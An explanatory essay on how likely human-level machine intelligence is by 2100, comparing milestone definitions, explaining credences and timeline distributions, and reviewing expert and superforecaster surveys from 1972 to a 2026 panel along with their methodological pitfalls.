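# The probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2100: why experts disagree and how to set a reasonable estimate

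## What is being forecast, and what a probability of it means

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine or set of machines that matches people at virtually all intellectual work. Computer scientists have been guessing when it will arrive since the early decades of their field, and philosophers, economists and professional forecasters have since joined them. Much of the argument is about how likely it is to exist by 2100. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the probability at "somewhere over one-half". In spring 2026, the median expert on a standing panel gave a related milestone an 80% probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

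The later estimate is almost thirty points higher than the one made sixteen years earlier, but the two are about different events. Chalmers had in mind a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. The panel's machine has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every desk job, at a limited cost. Strictly, the 80% is the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel's members will agree that such a machine exists.

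### Four milestones and a machine with no hands

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of what forecasters are trying to date. Four terms come up most: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labour, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and transformative AI. Some have more than one meaning. HLMI had a looser sense, shown in Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), before the large surveys of AI researchers adopted their present wording in 2016. A much-quoted definition of AGI comes from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

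The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as human-level. Suppose a company builds a system that does all desk work, from tax law to chip design, better than the best professionals and at a tenth of their wages. Because it has no body, it can't fix a leaking pipe, though it can explain how.

| Milestone | What it takes | Does the desk machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (the general idea) | Matching people at virtually all intellectual work | Yes |
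| AGI, in the 2026 panel's sense | Outperforming the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Yes |
| AGI, in OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Depends on how much valuable work is physical |
| HLMI, older sense | Carrying out most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Depends on how one counts professions |
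| HLMI, in surveys since 2016 | Unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than workers | No |
| Transformative AI | A change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution (one common threshold) | Depends on what the machine does to the world |

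HLMI is stricter than human-level AI because it requires a machine to do every task, including physical ones such as plumbing, while human-level AI requires only the intellectual ones. It is therefore inconsistent to give HLMI by 2100 a higher probability than human-level AI by 2100.

The cost limit in a definition matters too. Muehlhauser tried to make the older definition of HLMI more precise by requiring median human performance in 95% of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the human cost. A machine that cost $1 million an hour to do the work of a $100-an-hour lawyer would meet that cost limit but not the panel's, which is five times the human cost.

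Transformative AI, unlike the other terms, is defined by its effects. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when organisations put it to use, and when that use changes society. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after early adoption. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

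Some gaps between forecasts are harder to explain. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to deployment, which they think full automation requires. But the definition in the table requires only that people *could* build the machines, and occupations are made up of tasks. If the definitions are read literally, the two milestones should fall close together, so a 69-year gap is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording.

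### Whether the threshold is already behind us

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego, including the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived, as Erika Johnson recounts for the university. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the claim depended on changing the meaning of the term. They wrote that AGI used to mean robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on standard tests don't establish. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether there are people in them, even photographs they have never seen, but this doesn't show that they reason flexibly.

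That reply played down AI's mathematical results as solutions to isolated and sometimes obscure problems, a description that soon became outdated. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the company, an unreleased model produced the proof and a second model formalised and verified it, as reported in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). This does not affect the historical point about the word.

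The dispute intensified on September 3, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days, Jensen Huang, the CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The AGI Society pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test. Brockman had earlier called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

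Outside researchers were mostly unpersuaded. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would be very surprised if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told the same magazine that no definition was stable enough to judge the claim by. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser found that researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks machines achieved it years ago, once they had language. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, is still waiting for a system that learns far more from far less reading.

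Some of this dispute is factual. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, under the standard test set-up, and 99.9% under another that preserved its reasoning between requests. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cited independent researchers who attributed the model's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. But even an undisputed perfect score would not settle which abilities the word "general" covers. Astra clearly does not meet the strictest milestones in the table, HLMI in the current sense and full automation of labour, because it is software and can't do a plumber's job. Whether it meets the panel's milestone is harder to judge, because that would require comparing it with strong professionals in every desk occupation, which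 is much more than ARC-AGI-3 provides.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a term this vague can still be useful for forecasting. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay he wrote some months before Astra came out, he imagines hikers climbing a mountain whose peak is above the clouds. Haze thickens gradually around them, so they can't identify the step at which they entered the cloud. But "inside the cloud" and "above the cloud" were still useful ideas when they planned the hike, and they were right to pack ropes for the first and cameras for the second. Ord would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* article does, but when he wrote the essay he already thought it debatable whether existing systems counted as AGI.

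His picture explains why the dispute weakens some forecasts more than others. If the boundary zone is ten years wide, a forecast of AGI "by 2027" means almost nothing until someone fixes a definition. The dispute matters much less for a forecast for 2100, except among people who expect AGI to arrive in the 2090s. A forecast for 2100 still needs a milestone beyond the boundary zone, because on Agüera y Arcas's definition the probability by 2100 is 1.

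### Reading a distribution

A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in human-level AI by 2100 should equally value two lottery tickets for the same prize, one that pays if such AI exists by then and one that pays if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100 balls, 80 of them red, is red. A credence describes the person's evidence and judgement, not a physical property of the future, so two informed people can hold different credences without either having made an arithmetical mistake.

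A single credence covers one date. A *timeline distribution* spreads a person's probability over all possible arrival dates and must leave some for "never". Here are two invented forecasters, Ines and Karl.

| Arrival of human-level AI | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 10% | 1% |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 4% |
| 2041–2060 | 20% | 15% |
| 2061–2100 | 10% | 60% |
| After 2100 | 5% | 15% |
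| Never | 15% | 5% |

The *median year* is the year by which a forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. For Ines that is 2040, since 10% and 40% add up to 50%. For Karl it is about 2080, if he spreads his 60% evenly over the four decades from 2061. The *80% interval* runs from the year by which arrival is 10% likely to the year by which it is 90% likely. Ines's begins in 2030 and has no end, because she gives 15% to "never" and her running total stops at 85%. Karl's begins around 2047 and ends some time after 2100.

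You can't work out a forecaster's probability for 2100 from their median year alone. The first four rows add up to 80% by 2100 for both forecasters, although their medians are forty years apart and in conversation they would sound like members of opposing camps. A third forecaster could share Ines's median of 2040 but put 45% on "never", which would leave 55% for the century.

Most real distributions also have a long tail to the right, which can put the most likely year before the median. Ord discusses one that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI to arrive soon, held at the time. The distribution was for the arrival of systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

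Forecasters seem to ask about 2100 largely because it is a round number. Chalmers comes closest to giving a reason. Earlier writers had predicted dates within a few decades, and he thought a horizon of a century or more was conservative but still close enough to be interesting. A child born in 2026 could also live to see 2100, at age 74. The drawback of asking about 2100 is that Ines and Karl give the same answer even though they should be making very different plans for the 2030s. The horizon is also shrinking, from ninety years when Chalmers wrote to seventy-four for the panel.

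### What the number takes for granted

Many forecasts are conditional. In a 2014 survey that Muehlhauser reproduces, leading AI scientists were told to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Chalmers argued that human-level AI will come "absent defeaters", by which he meant anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to build it. His examples are disaster, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war or a ban on the research would count. He didn't repeat the condition in the sentence that contains his estimate of "somewhere over one-half", so that figure could be read as either conditional or unconditional.

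Removing the condition means averaging over the worlds that it had excluded:

P(arrival) = P(arrival | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(arrival | disruption) × P(disruption)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2100 if no catastrophe or deliberate halt occurs. She sees a 15% chance of such a disruption, and in that case still gives 20%, since the machine might come first or the world might recover in time. Her unconditional probability is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15, or 79.5%. The number falls whenever disruption makes arrival less likely, and how far it falls depends on her views about war and politics. Chalmers likewise observed that nothing internal to artificial intelligence can rule out these defeaters. A deliberate halt complicates the estimate because governments are most likely to order one when the machine looks close.

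The panel's results are conditional in another way, because its median year of 2050 assumes that the milestone arrives before 2100. A single forecaster who held the panel's median answers would put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, and the chance of arrival by 2050 at half of that, or 40%. The panel's conditional figure for 2065 is 75%, which makes the overall chance by then 60%, so this forecaster's unconditional median year would be about 2057.

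### Deep uncertainty

All this arithmetic assumes that a person has a probability distribution to work with. An insurer pricing a life policy has one, because mortality tables exist and actuaries agree on how to use them. Under *deep uncertainty*, people can't agree on the right model of events, or on the probabilities to put into it. The date of human-level AI looks like a case of this. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Muehlhauser found in conversation that he could sometimes persuade a person to change part of their reasoning, yet their overall estimate would hardly move. In 2015 his own 70% interval for HLMI was 10 to 120 years, but he admitted that on another day he might as easily have said 15 to 90.

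People who accept this diagnosis disagree about how to respond. Some would replace the single probability with a range of probabilities. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop debating precise odds and to treat forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for. Ord still assigns probabilities, but spreads them over a wide range of dates because he thinks informed people disagree too much for anyone to be entitled to a narrow distribution. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and is already doubling the pace of science and technology. Its median is 2038, and its 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even a distribution this wide implies a probability of arrival by 2100, which for Ord is a little under 90%.

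## What surveys of experts have found since 1973

Several thousand people besides Ord have answered some version of the question, starting with a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took in 1972 and published the next year. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) collected the early polls and reported their own from 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, the large surveys have gone to researchers who published at the leading machine-learning conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the results for 2016, 2022 and 2023, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives those for 2019.

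The Forecasting Research Institute has also questioned *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. It included them in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the tournament's answers on AI. The institute questioned superforecasters again in its standing panel, which is the source of the 80% figure for AGI before 2100.

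Each year in the table's last column is the year by which the group gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached. A dash means the response rate is unknown or doesn't apply.

| Asked in | Who answered | Response rate | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | – | Computing with intelligence "at adult human level" | 10 years 1%, 20 years 17%, 50 years 19%, more than 50 years 25% |
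| 2006 | 123 people at the AI@50 conference | – | Simulating learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence" | Within 50 years 19%, more than 50 years 41%, never 41% |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | – | Passing a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | 41% | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | 31% | HLMI, older sense | 2040 |
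| 2016 | 352 conference authors | 21% | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2061; 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 conference authors with usable answers | 20% | Machines better than the median paid human at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 conference authors | 17% | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2060; 2164 |
| 2022 | 80 superforecasters and 89 experts | – | "Advanced AI", a set of four tests | Superforecasters 2060; experts 2046 |
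| 2023 | 2,778 conference authors | 15% | HLMI; full automation of labour | 2047; 2116 |
| 2026 | Experts on the standing panel | – | AGI, in the panel's sense | 80% before 2100; if so, 2050 |

### The early polls

The published shares in Michie's poll add up to only 62%. The poll is also nearly useless for estimating the probability by 2100, because an answer of "more than 50 years" meant any time after 2022, which could be 2030 or 2500.

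At AI@50, held in 2006 to mark fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, the organisers asked for the *earliest* date at which machines could reach human-level intelligence. A vote for "more than 50 years" therefore ruled out earlier dates but didn't give a best guess of when it would happen. Because that answer covers dates on both sides of 2100, the share of voters who had this century in mind could be anywhere from 19% to 59%.

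With 41% voting "never", this is the most sceptical result in the table. The phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence" may partly explain this. On the same day the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought in a machine, and only 14% of voters answered "never".

The 2009 and 2011 polls were tiny, and their respondents were people who had chosen to attend conferences on advanced AI. The 2009 respondents expected a machine to pass a Turing test, which requires being mistaken for a human in conversation, by 2040, and to do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who ran the 2011 poll, asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Many later surveys use the same format.

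### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people. They received replies from 43 of 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where doubts about easy progress were common. They also heard from 72 of 111 people from two conferences on AGI, 26 of about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted.

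The four groups gave similar median years for a 50% chance: 2048 for the philosophy conference, 2040 for the AGI conferences, and 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. The combined median was also 2040, but AGI enthusiasts supplied 72 of the 170 answers, so 2050 is the better figure for the views of established researchers.

The most-cited authors' answers had a long tail:

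| Chance of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The standard deviation of 110 years doesn't show whether everybody in the group disagreed or just one or two people expected to wait for centuries. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and with 29 people a single remote answer has a huge effect. If 28 of them had said 2050 and one had said 2650, the mean would be 2071 and the standard deviation 111 years, almost exactly the published figures. The real answers must have varied more around the middle than in this example.

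### The thirteen-year shift

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which the conference authors gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. The year for a 10% chance moved only two years earlier in those fourteen months, from 2029 to 2027.

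Researchers changed their minds between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at two conferences and the 2023 survey to those who had published at six venues, but this difference explains little of the shift. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences with those who had not, and their 50% years for HLMI differed by about three months. Sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation, because the shift among people who answered in the same format both times was about twelve years, with a confidence interval of roughly eight to seventeen.

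It is less clear what they had changed their minds about. The surveys also covered narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Forecasts for the 32 tasks common to both years moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so a one-year shift is proportionally larger than it would be for HLMI, which explains part of the contrast. The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain, because 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in that survey had a later date in 2023, while HLMI had an earlier one.

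There is also a little evidence on how individual experts' forecasts change. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and were able to match both sets of answers for 49 of them. The year by which their combined forecast reached 50% moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. Its respondents answered before most of the progress of the past three years.

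### Superforecasters and the 2026 panel

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022. Forecasters worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. They estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm, by a given year, that AGI existed.

| Median probability that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
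| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The groups were 25 points apart on 2050 but only 10 points apart on 2100. However, at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, and there were only five AI specialists. Most of the experts in the tournament worked on other subjects, including nuclear and biological risk.

Participants in the tournament forecast when "advanced AI" would arrive. The term meant a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a classic Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts.

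The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In the survey of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If AGI does arrive before 2100, the median expert put the chance of it at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

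The panel's definition of AGI requires performance at the level of a 90th-percentile professional. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's results instead describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard, so a careful forecaster would give it a later date.

Four years before, the superforecasters' date had been fourteen years later than the experts', but now it was three years earlier. The milestones differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the superforecasters no longer look like the more cautious group. They may still have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had over the eighteen months to October.

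The change measured in the panel's forecasts since 2025 is in AI's expected impact by 2040, not in the date of AGI. Panelists rate that impact on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up by more than that and 11% moved down by more than that.

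The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered dangers, and the highlights in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) include no new date for AGI. If AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, the median expert sees a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. In surveys where people are told to assume no disruption, the probabilities of human-level AI would be somewhat lower if they took such catastrophes into account.

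### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive and others estimated when labour would be fully automated. The 69-year gap between the two estimates therefore came from different groups of researchers in the same population answering different questions, not from individuals contradicting themselves. The gap was about 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

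Someone in the HLMI group read the assumption about science continuing undisrupted, read the definition, and answered. Someone in the other group got no such assumption. She first had to date the automation of four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Then she had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to go, and date that as well. Only after this did the surveyors ask when *all* occupations would be automatable, and by then she had a stubborn example in mind. (The most popular choices for the last occupation were in computing and mathematics, the respondents' own line of work.)

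Grace and colleagues don't know which of these differences matters. The missing assumption can't easily explain a 69-year gap, because respondents would have to consider a long halt to science very likely. The search for the hardest occupation seems a more likely explanation. The later date could still be right, since people who think about "every task" in the abstract may forget the hard ones.

In the 2023 survey, the HLMI answers pass 50% more than half a century before 2100, but the full-automation answers don't reach 50% until 2116. A reader could therefore cite the survey as evidence either that AI researchers think human-level AI will probably arrive this century or that they think it probably won't.

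Although two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates generations apart, a large change in definition can also have little effect on respondents' answers. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the definition from every task to 90% of economically relevant tasks, and from beating all human workers to beating the median one. Their survey gave a date of 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers when combined by the same method, though the easier definition should have given a much earlier date.

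The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In 2023, half of the respondents who dated HLMI gave the number of years until its chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. The group that gave years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the group that gave probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057, even though both formats ask for three points on the same rising curve. The same thing happened in 2016, 2019 and 2022.

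One possible reason is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes it will get that high, while asking for the chance within 20 years lets respondents answer 5%. The headline year of 2047 comes from combining the two formats and falls between their separate results. The thirteen-year shift still holds despite this difference, since even the format that produced later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 than both formats combined had given in 2022.

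The 2022 tournament contains a starker example. After it ended, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, which they now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. Yet the superforecasters who answered both this question and the Bostrom question had given a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% that he would by 2100. The answers can be reconciled with some effort, because the later question had a stricter definition and no prizes depended on it.

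Hadshar reports that the superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would by 2100. The AI specialists gave 15% and 5%. Both pairs of forecasts are inconsistent, because thirty extra years can't make an event less likely. Differences of a few points between such medians therefore deserve very little attention.

The 2026 panel's AGI question also has a wording problem, because it is about what panelists will agree on. An earlier question to the panel caused similar confusion. The Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the panelists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would *choose* the rapid scenario in 2030. If everyone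 is sure that 23% will choose it and the rest won't, the chance that most of the panel chooses it is zero. The Institute corrected its description. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but experts can take years to concede that a milestone has been reached, as the quarrel over GPT-6 Astra suggests. The panel's dates are therefore probably somewhat later than its members' dates for the technology itself.

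### Who answers, and who doesn't

Suppose 15% of the experts invited to a survey respond, and half of those respondents hold some opinion. The share of all invited experts who hold it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents share it, to 92.5%, if all of them do. Only evidence about the 85% who did not respond can narrow that range.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check whether such refusals were skewing the results, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their colleagues did, while the one from the philosophy conference gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 55 years later than that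 group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but three responses are too few to settle the question, and anyone as hostile as Dreyfus would have kept refusing.

In 2023 the surveyors first offered $50 to one random batch of researchers and nothing to another. More of those offered money replied, so the surveyors offered it to everyone. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with a cause. They also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

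These imbalances would bias the results only if non-respondents held different views, and mostly they don't seem to. Citation count and time in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected HLMI. But respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected it eleven years sooner than everyone else, and people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply, so a corrected sample would probably give a marginally earlier date. Zhang and colleagues also found that their 2019 respondents were more often academics and less cited than non-respondents, but saw no worrying bias.

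These checks compare people's careers, so they can miss differences in opinion. Two professors with the same citation count may still differ in what makes one of them open the survey email. The surveyors' best reply is that only 7.6% of their respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and alarmists can't have dominated. That is some reassurance about bias, but it also suggests that few respondents had expertise on the question.

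### What the answers imply for 2100

A median year of 2047 or 2050 doesn't show how many experts think human-level AI is unlikely by 2100, and the surveys contain only partial information about this.

In the 2012–13 survey, seven of the 170 respondents (4%) said the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, and 28 said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated their medians, so their well-known median of 2075 for a 90% chance describes only the respondents who named a year. When the 28 are included, only about 42% of respondents gave at least a 90% chance by 2075. An unknown number of others put their 50% year after 2100, so more than 4% gave HLMI less than even odds by 2100, but the published figures don't allow a closer estimate. On an earlier question, nearly 18% had ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", which suggests more scepticism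 than their dates do.

The conference surveys never asked for a probability by 2100. The surveyors fitted a smooth curve, from a family called gamma distributions, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Imagine a respondent in 2023 who gave 12% for ten years ahead, 23% for twenty and 40% for forty. One curve in the family runs through all three points:

P(arrival within t years) = 1 − e^(−t/78.3)

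For 2100, 77 years ahead, the curve gives 63%, but she never gave that figure herself. She may have believed that if HLMI hadn't come by 2063 it was probably impossible, in which case her real figure for 2100 was little more than 40%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, and so can't represent the possibility that HLMI never comes. Averaging loses more information, because an average of 50% could come from a thousand people who all say 50%, or from five hundred who are certain HLMI will come and five hundred who think the idea absurd.

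Hadshar reports that in the survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters and 36% of experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, and most respondents had not yet seen much of ChatGPT. Some would have given at least 50% if asked about 2100 instead.

The 2026 panel asked about 2100 directly, and its 80% is the best single figure for current expert opinion. As a median, it is compatible with a large minority far below it. On another question with a probability for an answer, whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, the experts' median in 2025 was 60%. A quarter of them had said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. (OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has since overtaken the question.)

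Murphy and colleagues also measured how much of the spread lies between people and how much within each person's own answer. Their method splits the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each forecaster's answer + variance between forecasters

On the questions in the first three waves that let panelists express uncertainty, forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total and disagreement between them for 51%. Experts may not realise how much they disagree. In the 2023 conference survey, only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI.

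The panel's dates for AGI, 2039 and 2065, mark the middle half of a typical expert's own distribution, not the range that contains half of the experts' forecasts. A forecaster with 49% of the total variance has a distribution about 70% as wide as the pooled one, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the same held for AGI, the middle half of the pooled distribution would span about 37 years, compared with 26 for the typical expert.

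## The case for a roughly even chance by 2100

The median expert's estimate of 80% is recent. Between about 2010 and 2021, several writers who had studied the question closely put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 nearer to 50%, or gave ranges that included 50%. They considered this the modest answer because nobody knew enough to be much more confident in either direction.

### From Chalmers to Karnofsky

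In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100, an estimate he didn't base on any calculation. He put little trust in projections from faster hardware because he believed the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Two years later, Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon wrote of a "substantial chance" by 2100 but gave no number. Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, at the time. In 2013 he wrote in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. In 2015, when he gave his 70% interval of 10 to 120 years, he still wrote that people knew "very little"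 about the timing. He thought surveys and hardware trends pointed to this century, but "only weakly".

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* that a reasonable person could choose any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 for human-level AI within 100 years. In a March 2020 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord gave a 50% chance of something more intelligent than humanity. He said this fitted both his own knowledge of the field and the views of typical AI experts and the public, so anyone with a wildly different number ought to explain it.

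Holden Karnofsky gave the highest figure in this group in *AI Timelines* (2021). He was then co-head of Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Muehlhauser had written his 2015 report. He put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. By "transformative" he meant powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future".

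### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their work, it goes like this:

1. Nothing known in principle stops people from building a machine with human-level intelligence.
2. A large field is trying to build one.
3. Several different routes could succeed.
4. The evidence doesn't justify confidence that success is near, or that it is far away.
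5. So a probability near 0 or near 1 claims knowledge that nobody has.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. The brain, like every other organ, seems to be a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior, and such a simulation would count as human-level AI.

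Several well-known critics of AI reject some part of this argument. Roger Penrose holds that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers that AI needn't be an ordinary computer, so if brains exploit such processes, engineers might learn to exploit them too. John Searle argues that a system could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, and most of the milestones in the surveys are also defined by behaviour. The remaining objection is that the mind isn't mechanical at all, a view few scientists hold.

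But the first premise doesn't justify a probability close to 50% by 2100. Someone could accept everything Chalmers argues about brains and still put the probability at 3%. In a 2009 conversation that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that the laws of physics allow machines far smarter than people. He was talking with the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a self-improving AI within one to ten decades. Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable.

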